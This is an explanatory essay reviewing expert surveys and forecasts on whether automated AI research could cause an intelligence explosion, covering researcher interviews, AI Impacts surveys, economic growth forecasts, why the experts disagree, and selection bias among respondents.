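Rules to slow AI research would have to take effect before a runaway begins, so someone has to judge in advance how likely one is. Nobody has seen AI research run away, so expert opinions on this are informed guesses. Experts also answer several different questions, such as when AI will match people at every task and whether progress will then speed up. A person could expect both to happen soon and still not expect a singularity.

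### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182. They found seven of the 25 through a search for papers on self-improving AI and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

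The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions about how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks are. The interviewers introduced the intelligence explosion as AI that builds better AI, which then does the same "even faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. They then asked each researcher whether they expected this or doubted parts of it.

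The number who found it plausible depends on which answers count as a yes. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 14 doubted explosive growth without clearly dismissing recursive improvement. These views are consistent, because AI could improve itself recursively but too weakly to cause explosive growth.

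A shortage of computing power came up in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Kirgis and colleagues found that weakness in their agents the following year.

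Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. One former company researcher said people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The division wasn't complete, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher thought the change was already happening and would stay gradual.

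The sample was small and hand-picked, so 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80 percent of AI researchers, and Field and colleagues don't claim that it can. Their definitions also describe the result of an explosion as "exponential growth", but rounds that keep getting faster and better would produce steeper growth than that, so agreeing with such a definition is not the same as forecasting a singularity.

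### The chance of a tenfold speed-up

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked far more people more precise questions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts asked 299 of them, chosen at random, to assess the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

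These opinions hardly moved between 2016 and 2023, even though researchers came to expect human-level AI 14 years sooner. The share who gave the argument at least roughly even odds was 51 percent in 2016, 54 percent in 2022 and 53 percent in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, lists the year by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in a fourth survey from December 2024.

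In 2023, another 298 respondents assumed that such machines existed and estimated the chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The median estimate was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, so the typical respondent expected a very large speed-up but not a sudden one.

The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. In the fourth survey, researchers who estimated when machines could take over every occupation gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong. AI Impacts' *FAQ* advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

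A newer survey shows how loosely people use the terms. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 26 percent said recursive self-improvement already existed, and 21 percent expected it within two years. But 6 percent said AI far beyond the best human experts already existed, which few people would accept if the words are taken in their ordinary sense.

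### Forecasts of economic growth

The best recent survey on growth is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. It also surveyed 401 members of the public. Two of its fifteen authors, Halperin and Trammell, have published models in which AI produces explosive growth.

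Everyone forecast US growth four times: once on their own view of the future, and once each for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and automated researchers finish in months or days what used to take years. These are the median forecasts of annual GDP growth, leaving out the slow and moderate scenarios:

| Group | Own view, 2025–29 | Own view, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
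|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s is below the 4.1 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. They also expect growth to jump to a higher rate and then hardly accelerate.

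The AI experts expect growth to keep speeding up. A power-law curve drawn through their two median forecasts for rapid AI reaches infinity in the 2090s, while the economists' curve reaches it in about 2380. The dates only show how mild the expected acceleration is, because no single person's forecast has to follow either curve.

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Respondents also gave a growth rate that they thought the economy had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For the late 2040s, if AI progresses rapidly, the median of these rates was 7.0 percent among economists and 9.3 percent among AI experts. Some respondents forecast growth well above 10 percent.

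The growth survey's answers are hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' results. AI Impacts' respondents thought technological improvement would likely become roughly ten times faster within thirty years of machines outperforming people at everything. In the growth survey, both the economists and the AI experts forecast productivity growth of 2.5 percent in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly, only about two and a half times the recent rate.

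Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The growth survey describes AI that is better at most tasks, not all, and gives it less than twenty years to have an effect. "Technological improvement" could also mean better chips and medicines, and weak links limit how much those raise measured productivity. The survey procedure may matter too, because Karger and colleagues gave respondents historical data and the survey took about eight hours. This may have made respondents more careful, or may have tied their forecasts too closely to the past.

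### Why they disagree

Respondents to the growth survey disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. METR (2025) had seen the same problem in AI research, where people were getting better at measuring AI's research skills but still disagreed about what the measurements implied. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked a pilot group of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to forecast the resulting acceleration.

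People who expect an explosion point to how quickly AI has been gaining ability and to the feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to measurably raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These expectations of modest growth draw on the long record of US income per person, which grew by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years while those inventions arrived.

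The best reply to the economists is that an AI company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Slow adoption also delays growth without necessarily limiting it. If AI surpasses people in 2030 and takes thirty years to spread, we could infer little about the 2060s from slow growth in the late 2040s. And the 2 percent record comes from an economy in which people did the research.

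Economists reasonably reply that fast progress inside a laboratory may not spread to the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks are weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit total output. If so, software could improve a thousandfold while most of the economy was still limited by work such as building and nursing.

These replies are mostly about different things, so a company researcher who expects AI research to go ten times as fast and an economist who expects GDP to grow by 3.5 percent could both be right. Forecasts about AI research are therefore weak evidence about whether there will be a runaway in the economy, and vice versa.

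### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be checked yet, but some other forecasts about AI can. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts had expected slower progress.

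AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The respondents' median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, explains that the survey was meant to track something like a worldview in which automated research leads to a surge in capability. Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner made more accurate forecasts, which supports the fast view, but only its early steps, because high scores and revenues in 2025 are compatible with both a surge and steady growth.

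METR measures how long a task AI can complete half the time. One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that reaching 40 hours would take five more doublings of about four months each, which puts it in the spring of 2027. A year before then, METR already estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Progress on this measure was also faster than expected, but the industry's best scores on Epoch's index have stayed close to their old trend.

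Forecasts of the explosion have been less steady. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, AI research runs away in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date from 2027 to 2028 by the time it appeared in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In November 2026, the group published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

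Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but plans shouldn't rely much on a date that moves back by years and then forward again within two years. Success on related questions doesn't prove the date reliable either. The 1960 population forecast's totals looked good for about thirty years before it failed completely.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Most people who receive these surveys don't reply. AI Impacts got answers from 15 percent of the researchers it reached in 2023 and about 10 percent in the fourth survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, or 3 percent, finished the survey. If people with strong views are more likely to take part, the results will overstate how common those views are.

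AI Impacts has done more than most to check for selection bias. It kept its invitations vague, paid respondents $50 in 2023, and compared those who replied with those who didn't. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This suggests that selection bias had little effect on the extinction answers, but it doesn't directly test the answers about an intelligence explosion. The economists who finished the growth survey were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and location changed the results very little.

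People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth AI Impacts survey, because their employers now publish less at the conferences it draws on. These people know the most about how much AI helps with AI research, but they also have the strongest interest in the answer, since their employers raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Some of the sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues made this point. Company researchers themselves mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, so agreement inside a company is partly a result of who chose to work there.

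Academics have interests of their own. One professor described scepticism as a habit of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. Company staff who call their employer's main project a severe risk probably mean it, but warning that a product may become overwhelmingly powerful can also attract investors. Either group could be right despite its incentives, and we can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

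In the growth survey, opinions differed more within each group than between groups. A forecaster's employer is therefore a poor guide to their forecast, despite the contrast between AI companies and universities.
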